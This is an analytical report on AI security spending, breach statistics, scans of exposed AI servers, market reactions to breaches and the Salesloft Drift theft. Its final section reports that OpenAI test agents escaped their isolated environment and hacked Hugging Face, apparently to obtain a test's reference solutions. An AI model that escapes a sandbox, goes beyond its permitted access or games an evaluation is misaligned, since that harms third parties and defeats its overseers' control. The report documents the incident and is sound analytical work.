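Other surveys find the same gap between policy and protection. IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) covers the organisations of 113 security chiefs. Of these organisations, 66% had a separate AI policy, but only 19% had defences against prompt injection and 15% filtered their AI systems' output. About 71% had never tested their AI systems with simulated attacks, and 37% said that testing wasn't currently a priority. Writing a policy mostly takes staff time, while testing requires a specialist and custom work, so companies may be starting with the cheaper measure.

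Pentera's survey gives a much more favorable picture of testing, with only 4% of respondents yet to add any AI-related scenario to their simulated attacks. But the scenarios include phishing messages written with AI, which target staff and would threaten a company even if it had no AI of its own. When Pentera asked which technical controls protected respondents' AI, 75% said they relied on existing security tools and 33% said they had no technical controls. At least 8% must have given both answers, so the details are hard to trust.

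Executives may also overestimate how much their companies do on security. SANS, a security training organisation, asked security leaders and practitioners an identically worded question. Half of the leaders reported a formal programme for managing AI risk, but only 36% of the practitioners did. The two groups may work at different companies, which could explain part of the gap. If leaders do overestimate, surveys of security chiefs will make AI systems look better protected than they are.

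### Security's share of AI spending

Two forecasts by the research firm Gartner imply that spending on products that secure AI will be about 0.1% of all AI spending in 2026. One puts the market for securing AI at $2.8 billion in 2026 and $4.8 billion in 2027 (Gartner, 2026). The other puts all AI spending at $2.6 trillion in 2026 (Gartner, 2026).

This ratio understates the effort, partly because $1.43 trillion of the $2.6 trillion is infrastructure, mainly data-centre hardware. Cloud companies and AI developers buy most of that infrastructure, and a retailer that rents a model buys none of it. The ratio depends heavily on which spending is counted.

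| Kind of AI spending | Forecast for 2026 | Securing AI, as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| All AI spending | $2,596 billion | 0.11% |
| Everything except infrastructure | $1,164 billion | 0.24% |
| AI software | $453 billion | 0.63% |
| AI models | $33 billion | 8.7% |

The $2.8 billion also understates spending on protection, because it covers only software and platforms bought specifically to protect AI. It leaves out the work of engineers who narrow an agent's permissions, the ordinary security tools that 75% of Pentera's respondents use to protect AI, and the safeguards that developers build for their own models. In the 2026 IANS benchmark, software was 35% of the average security budget. If software made up the same share of spending on AI security, the full cost would be about $8.1 billion, or 0.3% of all AI spending. The true figure could be higher, because protecting a new kind of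 system probably takes more labour than running established tools.

Some of the $2.8 billion may not protect deployed systems. Gartner puts $508 million under AI application security, which seems closest to what the retailer's agent needs. Another $433 million goes to "AI usage control", which probably includes tools for controlling how employees use outside chatbots. Almost half of the total is categorized as "other".

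Gartner's forecast of all AI spending includes $51 billion for "AI cybersecurity", 18 times its figure for securing AI. The announcement doesn't define the term, but it probably refers mostly to security products that use AI. Treating the $51 billion as spending on securing AI would wrongly put security's share of AI spending at 2%.

Spending on securing AI is growing by 83% in 2026, compared with 47% for AI spending as a whole. Whether that is fast enough depends on how much companies stand to lose, which a comparison with total AI spending doesn't measure. For example, a data centre full of expensive chips may hold very little that an attacker could steal.

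### How companies decide

IANS found that ownership influenced whether companies raised their security budgets. Among companies backed by venture capital, 71% raised them, most often by more than 10%, compared with 52% of publicly traded companies. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that venture capitalists care more about security, since young companies that have just raised money can afford to expand everything at once.

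RH-ISAC asked security chiefs why they expected their budgets to change, and let them choose up to three reasons. The most common reasons for an increase were company growth (37%) and routine annual adjustment (34%). Only 20% cited increased risk, and 7% cited a breach or other incident. Where budgets were shrinking, 77% cited cost cutting across the whole organisation. These companies seem to budget mainly by ratio and habit, and only slightly by expected loss. The 7% figure doesn't show whether companies wait for an incident before they spend, because few have a serious breach in any one year, and those that do may well react strongly.

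Companies often protect AI with money taken from other security work. Nearly 90% of RH-ISAC's respondents expected to invest more in AI-related security, which covers both protecting AI and using it for defence. But 42% said this work had no meaningful effect on their overall security budget, and 28% were moving existing funds to pay for it. Only 26% reported a moderate increase in the total budget. That share was 44% among companies with revenue above $25 billion, a group of only about 26, and 21% among those with revenue below $2 billion.

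Pentera reports that 99.7% of its respondents expected the need to secure AI to raise security spending or staffing in 2026. About 78% expected protecting AI to raise non-salary spending, but only 66% expected total non-salary spending to rise. This suggests that at least 12% planned to offset the cost by cutting something else.

Priorities in RH-ISAC's survey shifted in the same direction. The share of security chiefs who listed ransomware planning among their main initiatives for the coming year fell from 32% to 17%, and the share who listed finding and fixing software flaws fell from 49% to 37%. The "other" category grew, and most of the answers in it concerned AI. If budgets followed these priorities, a company could protect its help agent better while leaving its customer database easier for an intruder to reach by another route.

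In Pentera's survey, 78% of companies paid for AI security out of broader security budgets, 1% had a dedicated budget, and 21% expected to add one within a year. Responsibility was shared between teams at 56% of companies. When PwC asked chief executives and security and risk leaders who was accountable for AI governance and risk, the most common answers were the technology department (29%), a dedicated AI leader or department (26%), and the security department (17%). A technology department that has promised to launch an AI agent by a certain date has a reason to approve it, and may also control how much the company spends on checking it.

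Security chiefs often work for the people whose projects they check. In RH-ISAC's survey, 81% reported to a technology executive, and 70% named competition between security and other IT work as one of their main challenges. Budget constraints came next, at 68%. In Pentera's survey, by contrast, only 17% named a limited budget as one of their two biggest barriers to securing AI, far fewer than named a lack of expertise (50%) or poor knowledge of where the company used AI (48%). However, RH-ISAC asked about security initiatives in general and allowed three answers rather than two. A larger budget could also provide some of what Pentera's respondents lacked, including expertise and the dedicated tools that 36% said were missing.

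Companies' spending on AI may also be vulnerable to cuts. When Exabeam asked which areas would be at risk first if the budget fell by 10%, 44% of respondents named AI and automation platforms. Exabeam calls this the top target for cuts, but respondents could choose three areas, and 39% chose security tools from outside suppliers. The stronger evidence is that 32% called AI the hardest investment to justify, while cloud security came second at 12%.

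### Projects that security stops or delays

Companies also give up AI projects, or launch them late, for the sake of security. ITPro's *Three quarters of firms have halted AI projects* describes a survey by the security company Aikido, which found that 76% of organisations had stopped, restricted or rolled back AI projects in the past year because of safety and security concerns. Among teams that release software several times a day, the figure was 98%.

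Managers do sometimes put security ahead of speed. But "restricted" could mean anything from cancelling a product to removing one permission, and a team that releases constantly has more chances to restrict something. The article doesn't give the sample size, and Aikido benefits if companies see AI as hard to secure.

Help Net Security's *AI deployments are stretching enterprise security to its limits* reports on a survey by NetFoundry, which sells secure network connections. The survey found that network changes, such as new firewall rules, added an average of eight days to AI deployments. More than half of the respondents named security reviews, compliance checks and coordination between teams as the biggest obstacles to making those changes.

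For the illustrative AI service that would gain $40 million a year from a new model, eight days are worth about $880,000, nearly three times the $300,000 that Pentera's respondents spent on security testing in an average year. This assumes that only the review was holding up the launch. If engineers were still fixing the product during those eight days, the review cost almost nothing. If hiring more reviewers shortened the delay, a larger security budget would bring revenue forward.

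AI also adds to security departments' other work. A survey by security company CybaVerse, also described by ITPro, found that 86% of security professionals expected models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos to help attackers find and exploit flaws faster, which would mean more repairs. More than two-thirds said their employer lacked the budget for the extra work. Departments without that budget have less money left to protect their companies' own AI systems.

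### Ownership, staffing and confidence

A survey by IANS suggests that factors other than a lack of money hold security back, contrary to what the case for bigger budgets assumes. IANS asked 113 security chiefs whether they expected to manage AI risk effectively over the next two years, and compared those who did with those who did not.

| | Optimists | Pessimists |
|---|---|---|
| Senior leaders have a fair or good understanding of AI risk | 80% | 48% |
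| The company has clearly defined who owns AI governance | 74% | 40% |
| The security chief controls the AI security budget | 81% | 50% |
| The security team uses AI effectively | 70% | 38% |

The optimists and pessimists differed by only 12 points in the maturity of their AI security programmes. They differed more in staffing, though accounts of the figures conflict. According to the press release, 41% of the optimists and 9% of the pessimists had understaffed teams, which would link understaffing with optimism. Lagonsin (2026), in *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes*, gives the same percentages for fully staffed teams, which is more plausible.

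IANS concludes that clear ownership and capacity, rather than more spending, distinguish the optimists. This makes sense, because if nobody is responsible for the retailer's agent, a new filter may sit unused, or three teams may each assume that another has checked what the agent can reach. In the Gordon–Loeb model, clear ownership would increase how much protection each dollar buys.

But the contrast with spending is too sharp, since a fully staffed team costs money and control of a budget is of little use if the budget is empty. The optimistic respondents may also rate their bosses, teams and prospects generously because they are cheerful people. The survey had so few respondents that the smaller differences are uncertain. If the two groups were about equal in size, a gap of up to roughly 19 points could easily be chance, so the difference in maturity might be zero or as large as some of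 the others. Most importantly, IANS measured confidence, and a security chief with informed leaders and a clear mandate might feel ready for an attack that would succeed anyway.

RH-ISAC's survey offers some further support for the view that money alone is not enough. Respondents rate their own security programmes from 1 to 5, based on a NIST framework. Between 2024 and 2025, reported security spending rose from 0.57% to 0.75% of revenue, but the average rating didn't change. Both measures are rough, and new spending may take more than a year to have an effect. The security chiefs predicted their ratings would rise by 11% in 2026.

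## Breach records and scans: whether weaker protection means more attacks

Breach records come closer than surveys to showing how often attackers get in, and internet scans reveal some weaknesses directly. If low security spending leaves AI systems exposed, companies that skip basic protection should suffer more attacks than similar companies that pay for it. Hardly any data on AI allow that comparison.

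### Access controls at breached companies

The most widely quoted figures come from the *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026*, published in July by IBM (2026), which sells security products. For the report, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducted 3,558 interviews about breaches at 602 organisations between March 2025 and February 2026. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* notes that Ponemon chose the organisations by judgement, not at random, and that Ponemon's researchers think the sample leans towards companies with mature security programmes.

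About 21% of the organisations had a security incident involving an AI model or application. Of these, 92% lacked proper access controls on their AI, such as role-based permissions and a second login check. The corresponding figures in IBM (2025) were 13% and 97%, but Ponemon draws a new sample each year, so the changes don't track the same companies. The 21% also doesn't measure a typical company's risk, because every organisation in the sample had already suffered a breach.

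To tell whether a lack of controls contributed to the incidents, one would need to know what share of similar companies without an AI incident also lacked controls. If that share were also 92%, controls would appear to make no difference. If it were only 60%, the odds of lacking controls would be 11.5 to 1 at companies with an incident and 1.5 to 1 at the others. If incidents are rare, companies without controls would then face nearly eight times the risk.

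The sample includes no unbreached companies, but a rough comparison is possible within it. Emerging Europe reports that 40% of all the breached organisations applied access controls to their AI models and data. Combining that with the other two percentages gives these approximate numbers:

| Breached organisations | Number | With an AI incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access controls on AI | 241 | 10 | 4% |
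| No access controls on AI | 361 | 116 | 32% |

These percentages are weaker evidence for access controls than they appear, because they may come from differently worded questions and some companies may have added controls after their incident. Interviewing only breached companies can also create a difference where none exists. Suppose access controls have no effect, and a group of 1,000 companies with them and a group of 1,000 without them each suffer 10 AI incidents. The companies with controls are larger and attract more ordinary attacks, so they suffer 90 other breaches, compared with 20 for the companies without. Among breached companies, the share with an AI incident would be 10% with controls and 33% without.

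The bias could also run the other way. Companies that use no AI have neither AI access controls nor AI incidents, so including them makes going without controls look safer than it is. A sound test would follow companies of similar size, industry and AI use, whether or not they suffer a breach, and record their controls before any incident.

### Causes and costs

The most common causes of AI incidents in IBM's study were compromised applications, plug-ins and software connections (27%) and cloud misconfigurations affecting AI (27%). Companies have dealt with both weaknesses for years, and fixing them doesn't require solving prompt injection. Only about 126 organisations had an AI incident, so each 27% represents about 34 of them.

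The average breach cost $4.99 million, up 12% from the year before. Prompt injection incidents averaged $5.89 million, and incidents that began with a compromised application or connection averaged $4.37 million. Model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private training data by querying the model, was the most expensive kind at $6.07 million. These averages are based on few cases, and Ponemon extrapolated the costs from interviews without checking financial records.

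According to Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*, breaches involving AI cost $5.33 million on average and others cost $4.70 million. The overall average was $4.99 million, so about 46% of the breaches must have been counted as involving AI. Only 21% involved an AI model or application, so the category probably also includes attackers who used AI and employees who used unapproved AI tools. The $0.63 million difference is therefore weak evidence of what it costs a company to leave its own AI poorly protected.

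The retailer's assumed breach cost of $5 million is close to the global average, but American companies averaged $11.5 million. At that cost, the filter would be worth $115,000 a year instead of $50,000, so an American retailer should buy it even at $80,000.

In IBM's original interviews, 64% of the organisations planned to raise security spending after their breach. When Ponemon questioned 456 of them again in May 2026, about 356 had heard of advanced AI models with strong hacking abilities, and 85% of those planned to spend more. IBM took this as a sign that companies are starting to act before an incident happens. But those planning to spend more were only 66% of everyone who replied, so if nobody else planned an increase, the share barely changed from 64%. All of these companies had also suffered a breach recently, so their plans are weak evidence about companies that have not.

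### Incidents despite bigger budgets

Cognizant (2026), an IT services company, polled 201 senior security leaders at American organisations. Over the past year, 97% had raised their security budgets, and 43% had raised them by more than 15%. Yet 83% had experienced an AI-related security incident in the past two years.

This doesn't show that the extra money failed. Only about six organisations had not raised their budgets, far too few for a comparison. The incidents also span two years, while the budget increases span only one. Many of the incidents may therefore have come before the increases and led to them (reverse causation).

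Cognizant also reports incident rates for organisations that were strongest on each of five basic practices.

| Practice | Had an AI-related incident |
|---|---|
| Detecting incidents within 24 hours | 67% |
| Complete visibility of AI models, agents and tools | 71% |
| Patching over 75% of critical flaws within 30 days | 72% |
| Guardrails on all autonomous agents | 77% |
| A fully implemented, centrally enforced AI security system | 78% |
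| All respondents | 83% |

Cognizant compares these rates with the overall rate of 83%, which understates the differences because that figure includes the better-protected organisations. For example, 38% of the organisations had complete visibility. If 71% of them had an incident, the rate among the rest was about 90%, a gap of 19 points instead of 12. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large in a sample this size, but organisations with complete visibility may have fewer incidents because they are smaller or use less AI.

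Even so, for each practice, at least two-thirds of the organisations strongest on it had an incident. But these rates, like a count of jailbreaks, give trivial and disastrous incidents equal weight, so spending that prevents the worst losses could leave the rates almost unchanged.

Organisations where a chief information security officer leads security had the highest rate, 93%, which Cognizant attributes to better detection. That is plausible, but companies may also appoint such an officer after an incident or because attackers often target them. If better detection does raise the rate, the 67% at organisations that detect incidents within a day is more impressive, because their fast detection would have raised it too.

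Cognizant says that 93% of leaders had experienced prompt injection but only 38% named it as a top concern. However, 93% can't have had a prompt injection incident if only 83% had any AI-related incident. The 93% may include failed attempts, or it may apply only to the leaders who named prompt injection as a concern. In the second case, it might only mean that people worry about attacks they have already suffered.

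### Which precautions go with fewer breaches

Economists have tried to account for reverse causation in studies of ordinary computer security. Gandal, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, used a survey of Israeli firms by the national cyber authority and the statistics bureau. In a 2022 working paper, they said they knew of no earlier econometric evidence that security investment makes incidents less likely.

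They addressed this with an instrumental variable, something that changes how many precautions a firm takes but affects incidents only through those precautions. They built it from survey questions about a cybersecurity directive. If the directive leads some firms to take precautions they wouldn't otherwise have taken, the researchers can see what happens to incidents without counting the precautions that firms took because of an attack. The method fails if the directive is connected with incidents in some other way, for example because attackers prefer the kind of firm that pays attention to it.

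*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies, reports that six easy precautions in the Israeli study cut the share of firms suffering an attack from 80% to 42%. The six were strong passwords, up-to-date systems, two-factor login, monitoring of individual devices, encryption, and avoiding software its maker no longer supports. This is some of the best evidence that precautions work, although the firms reported their own attacks and the study did not measure spending.

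Across the 18 studies, the precautions most closely linked to fewer incidents were installing security updates quickly and giving attackers fewer ways in by closing unneeded connections and enforcing secure settings. How well a company carried out a precaution seemed to matter more than whether it had one. Eleven of the studies came from industry, but commercial bias is less likely because the results give little support to any particular product, and an IT team can do much of this work by following public advice.

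Insurance claims offer another check, since a claim usually means a real loss. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, matches questionnaires from the broker's clients with a year of American claims and notices of possible claims. For each precaution, the study divides the incident rate at companies without the precaution by the rate at companies with it. The ratio was 5.58 for tools that automatically enforce secure settings, 2.92 for managing administrator privileges on staff computers, and 2.19 for aiming to patch high-severity flaws within a week.

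Each of these ratios compares companies on a single precaution, so it may partly reflect other differences between them. Companies that required two-factor login for administrators had slightly more incidents than companies that didn't. The login check is unlikely to attract attackers, so these companies probably had more worth stealing. The ratio of 5.58 compares the 96% of companies that reported having tools for enforcing settings with the 4% that didn't, and that 4% may have been careless about security in general.

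The share of incidents a precaution could prevent depends on how many companies already take it, as well as on its ratio. In this case, 24% of companies aimed to patch high-severity flaws within a week. If the ratios measured cause and effect, getting the other 76% to do so would prevent about 47% of incidents, while getting the last 4% of companies to enforce secure settings would prevent about 15%.

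A later analysis, Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), found that companies that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. Each additional 25% of computers covered by monitoring software was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. According to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk*, 91% of companies in the 2025 data had such software, up from 82% in 2023, so companies increasingly differ in how much of the company it covers. A survey that asks only whether a company has the software would miss this difference.

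None of these studies measures protection for AI agents. Their findings about logins, updates and settings probably apply to the software around a model, but the studies don't show how much adding a prompt filter would reduce losses.

### AI servers open to strangers

Scans of the internet don't depend on what companies say about themselves. For *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), Xu, Li and colleagues scanned the whole public internet nearly every day in the year to February 2026, looking for Ollama, a free program for running AI models on one's own computer or a rented server. Ollama has no built-in login, so anyone who finds a copy exposed to the internet may be able to use the owner's computing power and copy or delete the models.

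They found 152,137 internet addresses over the year but only about 13,250 on an average day. About a quarter of the addresses appeared for just one day, and a tenth appeared on at least 90 days. The daily count rose by 53% over the year. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 Ollama hosts, but that is also a count of every host seen over a longer period, not the number open at once. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) counted 320,102 public services, but it covered 15 kinds of software and included services that had some protection.

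Ollama normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. The official package for Docker, a common tool for installing software on servers, opens it to outside connections, and many tutorials tell users to do the same. A firewall rule would block those connections at almost no cost. Xu and colleagues also found that ten cloud and hosting companies accounted for 47% of their observations. Those companies could warn customers or change the defaults, so the cheapest fix may be available to a firm that neither made the model nor deployed it.

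Few owners seem to update their servers. For each of five known flaws, between 0.43% and 2.90% of the vulnerable addresses had a fixed version by the end of the study, and 30% to 65% had disappeared. Even among the addresses that remained, at most about 8% were updated. The share of servers with a flaw that let strangers bypass login checks fell from 61% to 41% in two months, but mainly because old servers went offline and new ones arrived with newer software, so the drop is weak evidence that owners were patching.

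The scans can't show how many owners are companies, what they spend on security or whether anyone has attacked them. Some of the servers belong to hobbyists, and some may be decoys that researchers set up to observe attackers. An old version number doesn't prove that an attack would work.

Other researchers have scanned for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI models to outside data and tools. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers, of which 40.55% required no login. Most of the open servers in a random sample were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, left open by mistake, where anyone could have read more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers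 and addresses.

Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that required a login through OAuth, the standard behind many "log in with" buttons, and found at least one security flaw in each. Some flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account. Setting up a login is easy, but doing it properly for an AI agent that acts on several services takes skill.

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested 414 MCP servers in July 2026 and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth, compared with about 70% in Zhou and colleagues' study. The 91.8% isn't directly comparable with the 40.55%, because a server without OAuth may still require another kind of key. Padilla also found that 41.6% of 464 servers had disappeared three days later, and took this as a sign that developers launch them quickly and skip security review. The missing servers could also have been demonstrations that someone switched off, or had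 temporary faults. After scanning about a million AI-related services, the security company Intruder similarly blamed weak protection on eagerness to deliver tools quickly, but a scan can't show why developers left services unprotected.

### AI tools that the IT department doesn't know about

A company can't protect an AI tool that its security team doesn't know about. In a survey by DNSFilter, which sells software for blocking websites, only 0.5% of respondents said employees used more than ten AI tools for work. But 15.2% of the more than 43,000 North American organisations in DNSFilter's traffic data for August 2026 connected to more than ten AI vendors. Help Net Security's *Companies are spending more on AI governance and getting less control* puts the difference at about thirtyfold.

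The thirtyfold gap exists only among the heaviest users. The typical organisation connected to five vendors, and the most common survey answer was three to five tools, so most respondents may have been about right. The surveyed organisations weren't necessarily the same as those in the traffic data. A connection to a vendor can also come from an AI feature inside other software that no employee chose, but DNSFilter's *The AI Tools Your DNS Can't See* acknowledges that some AI use bypasses the network, so the traffic data also miss some tools.

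DNSFilter blocked only 0.75% of the AI requests, but that may be because most customers want their staff to use AI. A better sign of weak control is how employees connect new tools. Among organisations where staff use AI for work, 36.8% let employees give a tool access to company systems before telling the IT department, and another 6.5% don't require them to tell anyone. About 46% of respondents said an employee had connected an unapproved AI tool to the company's email, documents or login system, and 20% said such a connection had caused a security incident.

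### Too little money, or cheap protection left unused

These records fit two explanations of why AI systems are exposed. Companies may spend too little on protecting them, or they may skip cheap, well-known precautions because they are rushed, nobody is clearly responsible for the system, or nobody knows it exists.

There is more direct evidence that cheap precautions go unused. Updating Ollama is free, and restricting which addresses can connect costs very little. The open customer database needed only a working login. Among the breached organisations in IBM's study, 29% regularly checked for unapproved AI, and only 19% said their AI governance and security teams coordinated their work. Cognizant found that 38% of organisations had complete visibility of their AI. Help Net Security reports that 74.5% of DNSFilter's respondents had larger security budgets than a year earlier, but more money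 will not protect a tool missing from the company's inventory. This fits the link IANS found between clear ownership and confidence.

The evidence that haste is a cause is weaker, since it consists mainly of servers that appear and disappear and the opinions of the people scanning them. Cognizant also found that 82% of organisations had paused an AI deployment over security concerns in the past year, so security teams can often slow a project down.

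The evidence that companies spend too little on security comes from precautions that need continuing work. Patching within a week, monitoring every computer and detecting incidents within a day all require staff, and the companies that do them tend to have fewer incidents or claims. Zhou and colleagues found flaws in every OAuth server they tested, which also suggests a shortage of skilled staff, who are expensive to hire. Breached companies often plan to raise their security budgets, which may mean they think they spent too little, although managers are also under pressure to promise changes after a breach.

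Much of the disagreement depends on whether staff time counts as spending. A company can inventory its AI tools without buying an expensive product, but a security team already at full capacity may never do it, so some neglected precautions are also a sign of underfunding.

Leaving a server open may also be rational under the economic models, for example if it runs a demonstration with no private data and a strict limit on computing costs. The customer database is different, because a login would have cost far less than a leak of 5,000 records. Identifying more cases like it would require matching each open system to its owner, the data it holds and the cost of closing it, and the scans are only the first step.

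## What a security failure costs the company: markets, courts and insurers

A leak from that open customer database would harm its owner and the 5,000 people in it in different ways. A company that looks only at its own accounts will weigh the price of adding a login against its own losses. Those losses can come from a lower share price, lost customers, lawsuits, fines or a higher insurance premium.

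### How share prices react to a breach

Investors value a company by its expected earnings, so a fall in its share price should reflect all of these costs together. Economists measure the fall with an event study, a method that *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026) describes. An analyst estimates how a company's shares usually move with its industry and the wider market, and uses that pattern to predict their return on the day of the news. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the predicted one.

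Suppose the retailer's shares usually move 1.2% for every 1% move in the market. If the market rises 1% on the day the retailer announces a breach, the predicted return is 1.2%. If the shares fall 0.5% instead, the abnormal return is −1.7%. Researchers add up the abnormal returns over several days, because news can leak early or take time to affect the price. They then average over many companies so that unrelated news about each one cancels out.

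The method works only if the breach doesn't also move the benchmark. When one AI developer announces a breach, investors may sell shares in its rivals too. If those rivals are in the benchmark, the predicted return falls along with the actual one, and the study understates the damage.

Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity*, studied 167 incidents at 73 listed North American companies between 2012 and 2022. The average abnormal return over the three days centred on the news was −0.74%, close to the results of earlier studies, which had treated the fall as statistically significant. Celeny and colleagues point out that shares in similar companies tend to move together and that incidents make prices more volatile, so 167 incidents carry less information than they seem to. After they corrected for both, the average fall could easily have been chance.

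Falls were larger after data breaches than after other incidents, averaging about 1.3%, with a margin of error from roughly zero to 2.6%. The average loss was $1.9 billion but the median was $105 million, because a few of the companies are very large. The study also highlights a fall of 5.2% at healthcare companies, but that figure is not statistically significant in its main results. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, a later paper by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, repeats these findings from the same data, so it adds no independent support.

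For a listed retailer worth $5 billion, a 1.3% fall in market value is $65 million, thirteen times the cost of the $5 million breach in the earlier example. A filter that halves a 2% yearly chance of such a breach would be worth $650,000 a year to shareholders instead of $50,000. But a manager would struggle to defend a budget based on that figure, because the true fall might be close to zero.

Since 2023, American listed companies have had to report a cybersecurity incident to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. *Impact of cybersecurity incidents on stock prices* (Ostertág and Stanek) covers share prices after 48 of these filings. Four came from industrial companies, whose shares fell by 21% on average within five days. The results look much milder when recalculated without those four.

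| Days after the filing | Average change, all 48 filings | Average change without the four industrial filings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −3.1% | −1.4% |
| 10 | −4.4% | −2.2% |
| 20 | −2.7% | −0.3% |

Some of the largest share-price falls had little to do with security. One company's shares fell nearly 62% in a day for a reason not directly linked to its security incident, and the company soon filed for bankruptcy. The 48 filings include updates to earlier filings, so they cover fewer than 48 incidents.

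### Share prices after AI incidents

Studies of AI incidents mostly cover products that failed without being attacked. Song, Deng and Wang (2024) examined 120 AI service failures in *Are companies better off with AI?* and found that company value fell afterwards. Small companies lost proportionally more than large ones, and recent failures reduced value more than older ones. Inaccurate output reduced it more than privacy failures, which suggests that investors react most when the product doesn't work. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average abnormal loss of 21%, but from only five companies, so one collapse could account for much of it.

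Investors may also worry about AI risks before anything goes wrong. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) compared share returns with 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles about AI risk and found that whether share prices reflect a risk depends on the kind of risk. The effect was clearest for news about information, governance and regulation, which has little to do with attacks on deployed systems.

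Many of the most important companies have no share price to study. For *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues collected 9,001 AI incidents from public databases. About three-quarters involved no company that files with the SEC. OpenAI, which does not file, was linked to more incidents than any SEC filer except Alphabet.

A single incident may have little effect on a large listed company. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to the provider's or deployer's filings, and in half of them the company never warned investors of that kind of risk, before or after. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Amazon and Apple had rarely warned of the relevant risk beforehand, possibly because a single AI failure is too small to matter to investors in companies of that size. Companies that supplied the AI system had given a warning before 58% of their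 incidents, compared with 24% for companies that only deployed one. The study measures what companies told investors, not what the incidents cost, so a company that said nothing may have had a cheap incident or kept quiet about an expensive one.

Small losses would also help explain small security budgets. Celeny and colleagues cite a 2016 analysis by Sasha Romanosky of more than 12,000 cyber incidents, which put the average cost to the company at $6 million and the median at $170,000. The median was about as much as a typical firm spent on IT security in a year, which suggests that modest budgets may be rational for the companies that set them. The filter that halves a 2% chance of a breach is worth $60,000 a year at the average cost but only $1,700 at the median. A company that cares about its expected loss should use the average, but a manager who asks a few peers what their breaches cost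 will probably hear figures closer to the median and may undervalue the filter.

### Lost customers

Studies that follow companies for longer find more damage. Celeny and colleagues review one by Lending, Minnick and Schorno, in which shares were still 3.5% behind their benchmark a year after a breach. Banks lost deposits, and other companies' sales fell sharply. Another study, by Kamiya and colleagues, found slower sales growth or lower credit ratings at companies that attackers had targeted. So customers do sometimes leave after a breach, even though they can rarely judge security in advance. But many other things can happen to a company in a year, and bad management may cause a company to lose both its data and its customers.

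### The theft from Salesloft's clients

In August 2025, thieves copied data from hundreds of companies that used the same supplier, Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. Its Drift product is an AI chat agent that deals with potential customers. Drift connects to its clients' systems, including their customer records in Salesforce, a widely used database service. For each connection, Salesloft held an access token, which lets one program into another without a password.

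According to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client note from the law firm McDermott, intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens. Between 8 and 18 August they used the tokens to export large volumes of data from clients' Salesforce accounts. CyberScoop reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. The thieves didn't have to fool the AI model, so a client that had tested Drift thoroughly against prompt injection would have been just as exposed.

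The clients had to do most of the cleanup. Google Threat Intelligence Group advised each of them to review every outside connection to Drift, replace the passwords and keys for those applications, and search all the connected systems for intruders. Suppose that took 100 hours at $100 an hour. Each client would have spent $10,000, for a total of $7 million across 700 clients. Hardly any company would sue over $10,000, so a cost divided among this many victims tends to stay with them, however large the total.

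Some of the people whose data leaked were even further removed from Salesloft. *Salesloft, AppFolio Face Class Action Over Data Breach* (Caulder, 2025) describes a proposed lawsuit over the information of more than 72,000 people. They had dealt with property businesses that used software from AppFolio, a Salesloft client. They had no reason to know that Drift existed, so they could not have chosen a more careful chat vendor. The suit names AppFolio as well as Salesloft, which shows that a deployer can face a claim for its supplier's failure.

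Salesforce faced lawsuits too. Security Boulevard's *Salesforce Faces Lawsuits Over Compromises of Third-Party Apps* (2025) reports that plaintiffs wanted better security around its platform, while Salesforce said nobody had breached the platform itself. Not all of these cases concern Drift. Bloomberg Law's *Only TransUnion Cases Set to Merge Over Salesforce Data Breach* (2025) reports that a panel of judges noted that criminals had carried out separate attacks on Salesforce customers and that most of the complaints before it didn't mention Salesforce. A federal court in California later combined 13 cases, and in May 2026 Salesforce asked the court to dismiss them.

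Salesloft had to pay for an investigation and defend itself in court. *The Implications Of Salesloft's Drift Data Breach*, from the market analysis firm Forrester, called the incident a "business crisis" that threatened Salesloft's reputation and its merger with a rival, Clari, announced two weeks earlier. The merger went ahead. destinationCRM's *Clari + Salesloft Partners with 1mind* (March 2026) reported that the combined company was retiring Drift and would refer its clients to another supplier. Salesloft presented this as part of a new partnership, and the breach may or may not have been the reason. Drift was still running at the end of May, nine months after the theft, so clients evidently didn't all leave at once.

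Salesloft now has a customer page with audit reports, certificates and answers to common security questions. Suppliers publish such documents because business buyers ask for them before signing. This demand gives suppliers a reason to pass audits, though Ross Anderson's objection to seller-funded tests also applies here.

### California's suit against OpenAI

When a failure harms many people slightly, a public official can sue on their behalf. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did so on 16 November 2026 over a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

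In July, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could find and exploit software flaws. The agents escaped the isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find the test's reference solutions. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July. The agents got in through two flaws in Hugging Face's software and reached five customer datasets that appeared to be linked to tests of hacking ability. Hugging Face reported no effect on other customers' models or data.

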